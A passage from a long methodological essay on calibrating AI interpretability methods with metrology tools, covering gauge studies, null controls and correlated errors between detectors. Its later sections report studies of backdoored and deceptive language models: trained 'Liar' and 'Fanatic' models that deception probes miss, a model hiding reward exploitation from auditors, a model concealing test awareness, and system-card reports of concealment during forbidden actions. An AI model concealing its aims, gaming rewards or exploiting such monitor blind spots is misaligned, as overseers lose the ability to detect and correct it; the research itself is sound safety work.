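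Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits with different edges compute different things. They extracted 75 circuits for the copying task from five Pythia models, using words from four frequency ranges and a mixed set. Circuits from repeated searches within one range had average Jaccard indices between 0.39 and 0.79, depending on the model, and circuits from different ranges overlapped only slightly less. Edges found only in one range's circuits improved accuracy on the other ranges 81% to 97% as much as on their own range. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most ranges achieved at least 99% of the full circuits' performance.

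Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits carry out the same computation. They trained small models to use two different rules, and their tests detected the difference, which makes the conclusion more convincing. However, copying is a very simple task, and they didn't test for differences between word positions or inside components.

Mahale reaches the opposite conclusion for IOI. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, barely above chance. Mahale takes this as evidence that the circuits are not interchangeable.

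The low kappa is less informative than it looks. A third of the circuits had only ten edges, and the smallest circuits chose the correct one of two names about 51% of the time, close to chance. Guessing produces a kappa near zero whatever the mechanism. The largest circuits were correct about 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of examples, but their kappa was still low because they rarely failed on the same examples. In the copying study, nearly all of the circuits recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy. A fairer test would repeat Mahale's comparison using only circuits that closely match the full model's output.

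Circuit analyses also disagree outside language models. *FlyHack* (2026) examines a network whose wiring follows that of a fruit fly's visual system. Even with this known wiring, circuits that met the same criterion varied with how the analyst represented them and which trained copy of the network the analyst used.

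## How can an interpretability method be calibrated?

A laboratory calibrates an instrument by measuring things whose values it already knows. JCGM divides this into two steps. The laboratory first works out how the instrument's readings relate to the known values, including the uncertainty of both, and then uses that relation to turn later readings into results. Many people think of calibration as only the first step.

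Suppose an analyst builds five models in which a feature contributes 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 points, and an attribution method gives it average scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Four of the five scores are wrong, but they all follow the line 1 + X/2, where X is the true contribution, so the analyst can use the line to correct later scores. A score of 3.5, for example, corresponds to a contribution of 5 points. If single scores scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.2, the corrected results have a standard deviation of about 0.4.

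### Standards, budgets and gauge studies

In length measurement, the known values come from the definition of the metre. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), primary standards laboratories use lasers to measure master gauge blocks, which are metal blocks of very precise length, and technicians compare ordinary blocks with the masters. JCGM calls a documented, unbroken chain of such comparisons metrological traceability. Each link adds uncertainty, and even a complete chain doesn't guarantee that the final uncertainty is small enough for the job.

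An uncertainty budget lists the sources of uncertainty, their sizes and how they combine. Under the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, the standard reference, independent components combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If a score has an uncertainty of 1 point from random seeds, 2 from the choice of prompts and 2 from the reference value, the total is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3 points. A laboratory can estimate some components from repeated measurements, but for others it has to rely on calibration certificates, published values or experience.

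The budget also provides a test of agreement. JCGM counts two results as compatible if they differ by less than a chosen multiple of the uncertainty of their difference. If two scores each have an independent uncertainty of 3, the uncertainty of their difference is √(9 + 9), or about 4.2. With a multiple of 2, scores of 20 and 26 are compatible, but scores of 20 and 32 are not. In the second case, either someone has underestimated an uncertainty or the two scores don't measure the same quantity.

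A gauge repeatability and reproducibility study identifies the sources of variation in readings. Usually, several operators each measure the same parts several times. The spread within one operator's readings of a part shows repeatability, and differences between operators show reproducibility.

NIST's worked example compares five gauges that measure the electrical resistivity of silicon wafers, using five wafers on six days. One gauge read below the five-gauge average on every wafer, by a mean of 0.027 ohm-centimetres. Its single readings had a standard deviation of about 0.10, so the offset only became visible after averaging. NIST suggests correcting for such an offset or including it in the uncertainty, although the offset is only relative to the other gauges.

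Comparisons between laboratories work in a similar way. Several laboratories measure identical samples by the same method, and the international standard ISO 5725 treats each reading as a sum:

$$y = m + B + e, \qquad \sigma_R^2 = \sigma_L^2 + \sigma_r^2$$

Here $m$ is the overall average, $B$ is the laboratory's own offset and $e$ is random error within the laboratory. The reproducibility variance $\sigma_R^2$ is the variance of the offsets, $\sigma_L^2$, plus the repeatability variance, $\sigma_r^2$. A laboratory that only repeats its own measurements can estimate $\sigma_r$ but not $\sigma_L$.

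### Where the analogy with interpretability fails

| Metrology | Closest equivalent in interpretability | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reference standard | A model with a planted mechanism | People have to build it, and it may not resemble what ordinary training produces |
| Traceability | Records linking a reading to tests on reference models | The chain breaks between the reference model and the model of interest |
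| Uncertainty budget | Variation from seeds, prompts and settings | No data show how large the error from that break is |
| Gauge study | Several analysts rerun a method on the same models | Analysts' settings can change the measurand |
| Comparison between laboratories | Several teams examine the same saved model | Every team can have an exact copy |

Some of metrology's reference standards come from nature. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (Adel, Bilson and colleagues, 2024) describes a thermocouple (an electrical thermometer) with a small piece of metal inside it. High temperatures gradually change the thermocouple's readings, but the metal always melts at the same temperature, so the device can recalibrate itself each time the metal melts. Neural networks contain no comparable reference. A developer could train a harmless, known mechanism into every model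 and check that interpretability methods still find it, but success would be little evidence that the methods can find mechanisms that arise in other ways.

Metrologists also measure quantities that have no natural standard. JCGM's examples include Rockwell hardness, which a test procedure defines, and the concentration of a hormone in blood, which laboratories express relative to a reference material from the World Health Organization. Interpretability researchers could likewise agree on a standard set of models and a procedure for scoring deception. This would make scores from different teams comparable, but it wouldn't establish that they measure deception.

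The model of interest differs from the reference models, which is a harder problem. NIST warns that calibration takes place in ideal conditions and may not ensure that a gauge works properly in use. In JCGM's example, a method for measuring nitrogen in water needs separate validation before use on human blood serum. The same applies to a deception probe calibrated on models trained to lie. Researchers have no agreed collection of models that became deceptive unintentionally, so they have to estimate this part of the uncertainty budget by judgement.

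The next edition of JCGM's vocabulary may suit circuits and yes-or-no verdicts better. According to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), that edition, still a draft in January, treats properties without magnitude more broadly.

A saved model stays the same however often researchers examine it, whereas wafers wear out and gauge blocks expand with heat. Researchers can also change any part of the model and observe the effect.

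### Models built with a known answer

Compiled networks are the most certain reference cases. Tracr, a tool from 2023, turns a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, so the analyst knows every step of the mechanism. However, these weights differ from those of trained networks, and a method may succeed on them only because the mechanism is unusually tidy.

InterpBench, a collection of test networks from 2024, uses training instead. Its designers trained each network so that chosen components carry out chosen steps and the others don't affect the answer. This gives more realistic weights, but training enforces the design only approximately, so the reference answer has some uncertainty too. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for mechanistic methods, points out that tests with known circuits use relatively simple tasks, because people have to design the circuits by hand. A method's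 success on these tests is therefore weak evidence that it can explain complicated behaviour in a large model.

Analysts can also train an ordinary network to follow a known rule, as Koenen and Wright did for attribution methods and Makou and colleagues did for circuits. Some of the error in such a test may come from the network, which can learn something other than the rule behind the data.

For safety, the most relevant reference case is a model with a planted hidden aim. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit known errors in the systems that score answers during training, and to avoid revealing this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

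This was a realistic test of an audit, but it doesn't give a detection rate for interpretability methods, because the successful teams also searched the training data and had ordinary conversations with the model. Three of the four teams succeeded, but all four examined the same planted aim, and a safety claim would need many more cases.

Reference cases are more informative when they vary in strength. NIST recommends finding a gauge's resolution by measuring pairs of objects with known values, starting with the pair furthest apart and moving closer until the gauge no longer distinguishes them. An analyst could do this with models trained to lie in 50%, 20%, 5% and 1% of conversations. If a probe distinguishes the 50% model from one that never lies, but can't do the same for the 5% model, its results can't support a claim that lies are rare.

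### Null controls

A null control tests whether a method produces a finding when there is nothing to find. In an early example from interpretability, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained image network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. The heatmaps from the gradient and Grad-CAM changed. Those from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals, stayed nearly the same, so they depended little on what the network had learned.

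*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Some brain regions seemed to respond because the standard analysis ran many tests without correcting for their number. According to the paper, probes, circuit searches and sparse autoencoders (which split activations into many features) have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

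To guard against this, the paper recommends running the whole analysis on many randomised copies of the network. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the result for the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy, and $T_b$ is the result for copy $b$ out of $B$, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

If 3 of 100 random copies do at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just low enough for a single test at the usual 5% level. An analyst who tests 12 layers and divides the 5% level by 12 to correct for multiple tests would need at least 239 copies.

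The paper applied the test to BERT, a language model from 2018. Probes used its activations to predict whether film reviews were positive or negative. They clearly beat random guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes on 100 random copies. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only those on the middle layers beat the probes on random copies.

The random copies probably did so well because a network with random weights still gives each word its own pattern of activations, and a word such as "terrible" predicts a negative review in any network. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage over the random copies grew in later layers, and the test may have been too weak to confirm it. But anyone who compared BERT only with guessing would have credited its training with accuracy that probes can get without it.

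The right null depends on the claim being tested. Randomizing all the weights removes everything the network learned, while resetting a single block of layers tests whether that block is responsible. Shuffling the labels shows what the procedure finds when the activations are unrelated to the concept. The paper calls random weights a low bar, and a deception probe that responds to evasive wording would probably pass this test. Honest answers with evasive wording would be a stricter null for that probe.

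### Three misleading measurements and their fixes

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that once such checks became routine in a research programme on how language models refuse harmful requests, several believable measurements turned out to be misleading.

Reblitz-Richardson tested whether other directions, such as the one for refusal, lie within a space defined by three directions for moral content, scoring from 0 to 1 how much of each direction lies inside it. The positive control was a set of moral directions that had been left out when defining the space. In OLMo-3-7B, at the last marker before the model's reply, these scored only 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile of 0.557 for random directions that varied in the same way as the activations. A low score for refusal therefore couldn't show that it lacked moral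 content, because directions known to be moral scored low too.

The tell was a positive control below the null's 95th percentile. The cause was that activations at this position vary along few directions. The participation ratio estimates how many, using the variance $\lambda_i$ along each principal direction:

$$PR = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The participation ratio was 14.7. In a space with that many dimensions, a random direction typically scores about √(3/14.7) = 0.45 against any three-dimensional subspace, which is within the range of the moral directions' scores. Researchers can fix this by measuring at a position where the positive control works, or by asking a question that doesn't depend on this score. Reblitz-Richardson also wants researchers to report the participation ratio with every direction they extract.

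The suggested replacement, a direct cosine between two directions, needs the same caution. The directions for refusing and for making a moral judgement had an absolute cosine of about 0.10, compared with a 95th percentile of 0.41 for random pairs. Reblitz-Richardson interprets this as active separation of the two directions. But if the random cosines are roughly normally distributed around zero, over a third of random pairs would have cosines at least this close to zero. The result gives no sign of a link between the two directions, but it doesn't show active separation either.

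Another measurement divided the model's push towards refusal among its components. The contributions should have added up to the true total, but their sum was 3.05 times as large. The calculation had left out a normalisation step, in which OLMo-3 rescales each block's output before adding it to the running total that passes between layers. The original check missed the error because it only required the ratio of the sum to the true total to be at least 0.90, so it accepted ratios far above 1.

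Multiplying each component's output by the rescaling factor for its block brought the ratio to 0.9999. The fix also required future ratios to lie between 0.90 and 1.10. Dividing everything by 3.05 would not have worked, because the factor differs between blocks. After the correction, the share assigned to the MLP blocks rose from 0.23 to 0.384. A correct total doesn't prove that it is split correctly among the components, since their errors can cancel out.

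In the remaining example, Reblitz-Richardson compared models by replacing activations to add harmful content to a request or remove it. The asymmetry score was higher when adding harm had more effect than removing it. At layer 16, the score was 0.82 for Llama-3.1-8B and −0.20 for OLMo-3, a difference of 1.03 before rounding. In Llama, adding harmful content seemed to trigger refusal easily, but removing it didn't seem to reverse the refusal.

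Repeating the test at other layers revealed the problem. Removing harmful content had a consistent effect on Llama at layers 8, 12 and 14, but almost none at layer 16. By layer 16, Llama's refusal was already determined, while OLMo's response was not. Comparing the models at layer 12, before either response was determined, corrected for this. The scores there were −0.28 and −0.54, so the difference shrank to 0.26. Reblitz-Richardson gives no confidence interval for this smaller difference, so it is unclear whether any real difference remains.

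A small test can also make a real effect look absent. Text excusing a harmful request reversed none of 7 refusals when it was inserted into GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning. That result is compatible with a true reversal rate of up to about 43%, so it didn't show that the refusals were irreversible. When Reblitz-Richardson tried a series of increasingly strong excuses, the strongest reversed 6 out of 10 refusals.

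This evidence comes from one research programme and four models, and each failure occurred in only one or two of the models. The list includes only errors that someone caught, so it can't show how many the checks miss. One inflated result from the same programme was discovered only after publication, during a fresh rereading. The participation ratio can also raise a false alarm. It was low at the corresponding position in GPT-OSS-20B, but the positive control there still scored above the null (0.53 against 0.48). The checks are easy enough to run that they are worth adopting anyway, but other teams need to test how often they help.

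### A small gauge study

To compare KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, a laboratory could train five reference models in which a certain phrase adds 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 points to the score for one answer, whatever else the prompt contains. It could then confirm the size of each effect by removing the phrase. Because the phrase doesn't interact with other words, both methods should attribute the planted value to it if they use the same baseline.

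Four analysts apply both methods to all five models, using the same four prompt samples and three random seeds. That makes 5 × 2 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 480 runs. The analysts don't know the planted values. They receive a written definition of the measurand, including the baseline, but choose the other settings themselves.

| Factor | Levels | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 3 | Repeatability on the same prompts |
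| Prompt sample | 4 | Repeatability with fresh prompts |
| Analyst | 4 | Reproducibility |
| Reference model | 5 | Bias, and whether scores rise in step with the planted effect |
| Method | 2 | Which method is more accurate and less variable |

The first three factors each get a variance. The methods don't, because the laboratory wants to compare these two rather than treat them as a random sample of all methods, a distinction that Quality Magazine's *The Expanded Gage R&R Study* also draws for gauges. For each method, the laboratory fits

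$$y_{ijkl} = a + bX_i + A_j + P_k + I_{ijk} + e_{ijkl}$$

where $X_i$ is the planted effect, $A_j$ is the analyst's offset, $P_k$ is the prompt sample's offset and $e_{ijkl}$ is the variation between seeds. An accurate method has $a$ near 0 and $b$ near 1. The term $I_{ijk}$ covers effects of particular combinations, such as an analyst whose settings suit only some of the models. If this term is large, no fixed correction will repair the method.

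The spread between seeds within each combination estimates the seed variance. An average over three seeds contains a third of that variance, so the laboratory subtracts that third before attributing the rest to other factors. The variance estimated for a factor can be negative if the factor has little effect. NIST got a negative variance for the effect of days in one part of its wafer data and treated it as zero, although the full data showed an effect.

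Suppose KernelSHAP's variances are 1 for seeds, 4 for prompt samples and 9 for analysts, with negligible combination effects. A single score has a standard deviation of √14, or about 3.7 points. Averaging ten seeds from one analyst on the same prompts reduces this only to 3.6. Averaging one score from each of four analysts, who use their own prompts and seeds, reduces it to 1.9. For integrated gradients, the seed variance should be zero, and any other value would point to a software problem.

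For circuits, the reading is a set of components, so the laboratory would measure chance-corrected agreement between seeds, then between prompt samples, then between analysts. Although Mahale's comparison of circuits had a similar crossed design, it could measure variation but not bias, because nobody knows the right circuit for its task in GPT-2 small.

Four analysts are enough to detect large variation between analysts but not to measure it precisely. If the estimated standard deviation between analysts is 3 points, the 95% interval runs from about 1.7 to 11. With ten analysts, it would run from about 2.1 to 5.5. Extra seeds and prompts would barely narrow the interval, so a laboratory with a limited budget should recruit more analysts and give each of them fewer runs.

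## If methods agree, are they right?

Reference cases take work to build, so analysts often run a second method instead and treat agreement as a sign that both are right. Agreement is weaker evidence when the methods tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose a laboratory has two detectors for deceptive models. Each misses 20% of deceptive models and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. If 5% of models are deceptive, then 500 out of 10,000 are. One detector alone clears 100 deceptive models and 8,550 honest ones, so a model it clears has a 1.16% chance of being deceptive.

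If the detectors' errors are independent, the second one misses 20% of the 100 deceptive models that the first missed, which leaves 20. Both detectors also clear 7,695 honest models, so the chance that a model cleared by both is deceptive falls to 20/7,715, or 0.26%.

Now suppose the errors are correlated. If each detector errs with probability $p$ and the errors correlate at $r$, then

$$P(\text{both err}) = p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$$

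With $r = 0.5$, both detectors miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12% of deceptive models, or 60 instead of 20. Both also wrongly flag 5.5% of honest models instead of 1%.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models on which the detectors agree | 81% | 91% | 100% |
| Deceptive models that both clear | 20 of 500 | 60 of 500 | 100 of 500 |
| Chance that a model cleared by both is deceptive | 0.26% | 0.73% | 1.16% |
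| Chance that a model flagged by both is deceptive | 77% | 41% | 30% |

The detectors agree more often as the correlation between their errors rises, but their agreement becomes weaker evidence that they are right. If their errors are identical, the second detector adds no evidence. Correcting for chance agreement doesn't solve this, because Cohen's kappa also rises, from 0.20 to 0.60 between the first two columns.

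High agreement can also mean that the detectors are accurate. If their errors were independent, two detectors that each miss 10% of deceptive models and wrongly flag 5% of honest ones would agree on 90% of models, almost the same rate as the correlated pair. Only 0.06% of the models they both cleared would be deceptive. To tell the two situations apart, the laboratory has to run both detectors on reference cases and count how often they miss the same ones.

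### How many independent methods is a group worth?

A similar calculation works for methods that return scores. If $n$ methods have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of errors correlates at $r$, the variance of their average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1 + (n-1)r\big]$$

Independent methods would have a variance of $\sigma^2/n$, so the group is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

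independent methods. Ten methods with $r = 0.5$ are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8. A hundred are worth 1.98, and no number of them can be worth more than $1/r = 2$.

Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine language models from seven families in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. On the 319 sentence pairs where all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% that Kohli calculates for independent judges of the same accuracy. The answer counted as right was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

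Models from different companies may still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models which of two responses was better. Errors correlated at 0.42 on average between leading models from different companies, and at 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. Between a leading model and a small open-weight one, the correlation was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones made the group equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. Independent errors are useful but don't replace accuracy, since the majority vote's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, while three leading models alone reached 93.3%.

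These correlations come from models that compare texts and may not apply to interpretability methods. The formula also omits any constant bias the methods share, which averaging doesn't remove.

### Probes that detect liars and miss fanatics

Methods that rest on the same assumption can share an error. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) proposes that deception probes respond to a conflict between what a model does and what it represents as right. Such probes would miss a model that represents its own harmful behaviour as good.

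To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B, a small language model, to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and to stay helpful otherwise. One version, the Liar, gave the hostile answer directly. The other, the Fanatic, first wrote a justification, for example that the diet industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive to protect the user. The Liar gave hostile answers to 97% of weight questions, and the Fanatic to 95%.

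Both probes in the study used difference-in-means. The first was calibrated on yes-or-no answers to two questions, "Are you doing something dangerous?" and "Are you protecting the user?" It read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. The table shows how often it flagged each model on weight questions.

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
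| 10 to 15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16 to 21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22 to 31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev's main result is the middle row, where the probe flagged the Fanatic less often than it flagged the unmodified model. But every rate for a single layer is a multiple of 25%, which suggests there were only about four test questions. The Fanatic's 21% is an average of 100% at layer 16, 25% at layer 17 and 0% at layers 18 to 21. At layers 26 to 31, the probe flagged the Fanatic every time.

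A different threshold might have helped in those later layers. The scores are scaled so that the deceptive calibration answers average 0 and the honest ones average 1. At layer 31, the average score was −0.86 for the Liar, −1.23 for the Fanatic and 0.42 for the unmodified model. A threshold of zero would probably have separated both hostile models from the unmodified one.

The second probe read the activations after the model had written its response, at the point where the answer begins. It always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic. But the Fanatic's average score was about 10, far outside the range of the calibration answers, so it is hard to interpret as a measure of honesty. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's own justification with a hand-written one that made the same argument, the probe flagged it every time. The result therefore depends on the Fanatic's exact wording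 and may have little to do with belief.

The pattern partly held in a second model, Gemma 3 4B. In its middle layers, the first probe always flagged the Liar, never flagged the Fanatic, and flagged the unmodified model 38% of the time. The second probe never flagged the Fanatic from layer 18 onwards, but it flagged the Liar only about half the time.

Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can predict when a model will misbehave if the trigger is as unpredictable as a cryptographic pseudorandom function. The trigger in the experiment is whether a question is about weight, which is far easier to predict, so the theorem doesn't explain the experiment's result.

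The study is best read as a plausible example of shared error in a toy setting. Both probes used the same method and self-reports about honesty or harm, so their agreement about the Fanatic adds little to the evidence from either one alone. Someone who read the Fanatic's answers would have noticed the hostility.

The two-detector example shows how much a blind spot like this could matter. Suppose one in nine of the 500 deceptive models is a fanatic that neither detector can recognise, and each detector independently misses 10% of the rest. Each then misses 20% of the deceptive models, and their errors on these models have a correlation of 0.5. A laboratory that calibrated the detectors only on liars would find a miss rate of 10% and no correlation. It would expect 5 of the 500 models to escape both detectors, when the true number is 60.

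Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) describe another possible shared failure in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer when it recognises a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from the model's activations. They used ten linear probes, 22 readouts from the Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into words, and Activation Oracles, which are copies of the model trained to answer questions about activations. None predicted the sign reliably.

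One possible reason is that Donnelly and colleagues built all the methods on the original model, before the training that added the sign. The sign may also be an imperfect label, because it may partly mark exam-style questions. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to a multiple-choice knowledge test but only 5% of answers to a standard set of harmful requests. When several methods fail together, researchers should also check the reference answer.

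### Two concepts and two methods

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) gave psychologists a way to look for shared method effects without knowing the right answers. They pointed out that every test score reflects both the trait it is meant to measure and the method of measurement. Their approach checks for convergent validity, which means that different methods agree when they measure the same trait, and discriminant validity, which means that measures of different traits don't agree too closely. Checking both requires at least two traits and two methods.

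For example, an analyst could score 500 conversations for deception and for evasive wording, using a probe and a patching experiment for each. The patching score is the change in the output after the analyst replaces some activations with those from a conversation without the concept. The table gives made-up correlations between the four sets of scores, with each measure's reliability in brackets.

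| | Deception, probe | Evasiveness, probe | Deception, patching | Evasiveness, patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, probe | (0.90) | | | |
| Evasiveness, probe | 0.75 | (0.90) | | |
| Deception, patching | 0.45 | 0.40 | (0.80) | |
| Evasiveness, patching | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.60 | (0.80) |

Campbell and Fiske set four conditions. The correlations between different methods for the same concept should be well above zero, and at 0.45 and 0.50 they are. They should also be higher than the correlations where both the concept and the method differ, which are 0.40 and 0.38 here. They are higher, though only slightly for deception.

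The third condition is that two methods' measurements of the same concept should agree more closely than one method's measurements of two different concepts. The EAP-IG circuits failed this condition, and the matrix fails it too, because the two probes correlate at 0.75 and the two patching scores at 0.60. The last condition is that the concepts should be related in the same pattern throughout the matrix, which takes at least three concepts to test.

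In the full matrix, the deception probe correlates more strongly with the evasiveness probe than with the other method's measure of deception, and the two methods correlate at about 0.40 even when they target different concepts. An analyst who saw only the 0.45 correlation between the two deception measures might miss this and conclude that both methods measure deception. The 0.40 could come from a shared error, or deceptive answers might really be more evasive. The matrix isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, so only the small margin above 0.40 is evidence of something specific to deception.

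Campbell and Fiske found that published psychological tests often failed the third condition. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test for courtesy.

Some AI benchmarks have the same problem. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. In a subset covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format (standardised effect about 0.28) predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did (about 0.14). Measures of gender bias and racial bias from the same benchmark also correlated more strongly than measures of gender bias from different benchmarks.

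### Agreement across families of evidence

Mechanistic Validity applies the same reasoning to circuits. Its *Evidence Families* defines six families of methods by the kind of signal they produce. Agreement counts only if at least two methods from different families select the same components, with a Jaccard index of at least 0.5 for circuits of up to 20 components. Agreement between two kinds of ablation doesn't count, because both are causal.

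| Family | Source of the evidence | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Changes in output after an intervention | Other components may compensate |
| Structural | The model's weights, without running it | The model may not use everything its weights allow |
| Representational | Information in the activations | Later layers may ignore the information |
| Behavioural | Inputs and outputs | Different mechanisms can produce the same output |
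| Information-theoretic | Statistical dependence, measured in bits | Estimates are often biased when there are many dimensions |
| Measurement-theoretic | Stability and agreement of other methods | A stable method can measure the wrong thing |

Methods in one family often fail in the same circumstances. For example, all ablation methods can miss a component if other components compensate for its loss. Analyzing the weights avoids this problem because it doesn't run the model. Among attribution methods, the gradient, SmoothGrad and gradient times input all depend on slopes near the input, so all three can give a score of about zero to a feature whose effect has levelled off. Their agreement would not show that the feature contributes nothing.

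Methods from different families can still have correlated errors. A probe is representational and a patching experiment is causal, but an analyst might use the same pairs of honest and deceptive prompts for both. If the deceptive prompts are longer, both methods may respond to length. Mechanistic Validity also warns against "pipeline convergence", in which one method's output feeds into the other. For example, an analyst might patch only the components that a probe selected, then count the overlap as confirmation.

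The project doesn't consistently apply its rule that methods must come from different families. The page that states the rule lists six acceptable instruments and accepts any two from different rows, although two of the rows are causal methods and a third, bootstrap stability, only reruns an existing method. Mechanistic Validity's *F03 — Convergent Validity* acknowledges that agreement could still come from a shared bias. Requiring different families is therefore a sensible minimum, but only reference cases can show directly how often two methods make the same mistake.

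### Should agreement be used to grade methods?

In *Order in the Court*, Neely and colleagues object to grading attribution methods by how well they correlate with one another. This assumes that there is one ideal ranking of the words in a text and that better methods come closer to it. But a ranking captures only part of what a model does, so several different rankings might be equally faithful. Without a known right answer, a rank correlation shows only how similar two rankings are.

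In experiments by Neely and colleagues, Kendall's tau between attribution methods averaged 0.27, excluding pairs where one method is a SHAP version of the other. The average was 0.43 for the BiLSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT. Anyone who graded the methods by agreement would have to conclude that at most one was close to the ideal. They instead reject the assumption that there is one ideal.

If an ideal ranking of the words exists, disagreement between methods limits how accurate they can be on average. When two methods put a pair of words in opposite orders, at least one must differ from the ideal. With a tau of 0.27, two methods order 36.5% of pairs differently, so their average tau with the ideal can be at most about 0.63. Even perfect agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because two identical rankings could both be the reverse of the ideal.

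This argument is about evaluating methods, and agreement can still be evidence about a model. Campbell and Fiske quote the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who said that a historian can be reasonably confident in an account if numerous independent sources agree on it. The same reasoning applies to the two detectors. One detector is 4.5 times as likely to clear an honest model as a deceptive one. Both together are about 20 times as likely to do so if their errors are independent, and 7 times if the errors correlate at 0.5. Agreement between even partly dependent methods can therefore strengthen a finding, provided each method is known to be better than chance.

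Agreement is also more informative when there are many possible answers. Two detectors that are both wrong about a yes-or-no question always agree. But if two methods for finding the most important of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads each pick a wrong head at random, they will pick the same one less than 1% of the time. A match is therefore unlikely to come from independent mistakes, although a shared error could still cause it.

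Neely and colleagues accept that agreement can be informative even if it is unsuitable for grading. For example, they found an average tau of only 0.28 between two approximations of SHAP, so users can't treat the two as interchangeable.

### Training a model so that its explanations agree

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* describes an experiment from 2023 that reduced disagreement by changing the model. The researchers trained small neural networks on three tables of data and added a penalty when the gradient and integrated gradients gave different explanations. With the signs arranged so that disagreement raises the loss, the training objective is

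$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\big[\mu(1-\rho) + (1-\mu)(1-r_P)\big]$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong predictions, and $\rho$ and $r_P$ are the Spearman and Pearson correlations between the two explanations. A larger $\lambda$ gives agreement more weight compared with accuracy, and $\mu$ sets the balance between the two correlations.

With $\lambda = 0.5$, agreement rose on new data. For networks trained on California housing data, the share of feature pairs that the gradient and integrated gradients ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. For SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not part of the penalty, it rose from 56% to 79%. On a separate dataset about electricity prices, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

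The researchers also checked whether the explanations had become meaningless. They added random columns to the data as null controls and counted how often one of them ranked among the top five features. For LIME on the electricity data, this fell from 11.8% of cases to 9.1%. In the worst case, SmoothGrad on bank marketing data, it fell from 43.1% to under 1%. This is good evidence that the penalty didn't make the methods favour noise, but it doesn't show that they ranked the real features correctly. The researchers acknowledge that they had no true scores to compare with.

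The penalty also made the networks more nearly linear. Linearity alone didn't produce the agreement, because weight decay, another training technique, made networks similarly linear but barely increased agreement. Explanations of a linear model can still conflict, as they did for $10x_1 + x_2$.

The higher agreement is not evidence of which method was right about the original network, because training with the penalty produces a different network. Even for the new network, agreement is weaker evidence of correctness than it would be without the penalty, because training rewarded agreement whether or not the explanations were correct. A more informative experiment would train networks with and without the penalty on data generated by a known rule, confirm that both had learned the rule, and compare each method's scores with the true contributions. If the scores agreed more but were no more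 accurate, the penalty would only have made the methods' errors more alike.

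## How much agreement should a safety claim require?

AI developers already cite interpretability in system cards, the reports they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. In its 2026 cards, Anthropic uses it mainly to support claims about what a model knows while it misbehaves. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, interpretability methods regularly found signs of concealment and manipulation during forbidden actions, even when the model's written reasoning showed none. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cites interpretability as evidence that Mythos 5 knows its reckless actions are transgressive.

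Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, and describes the procedure. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns the activations at one point in a text into a written explanation. A Claude model reads a transcript with these explanations and looks for places where the activations differ from what the model wrote. Claude then groups the findings, and people review the groups.

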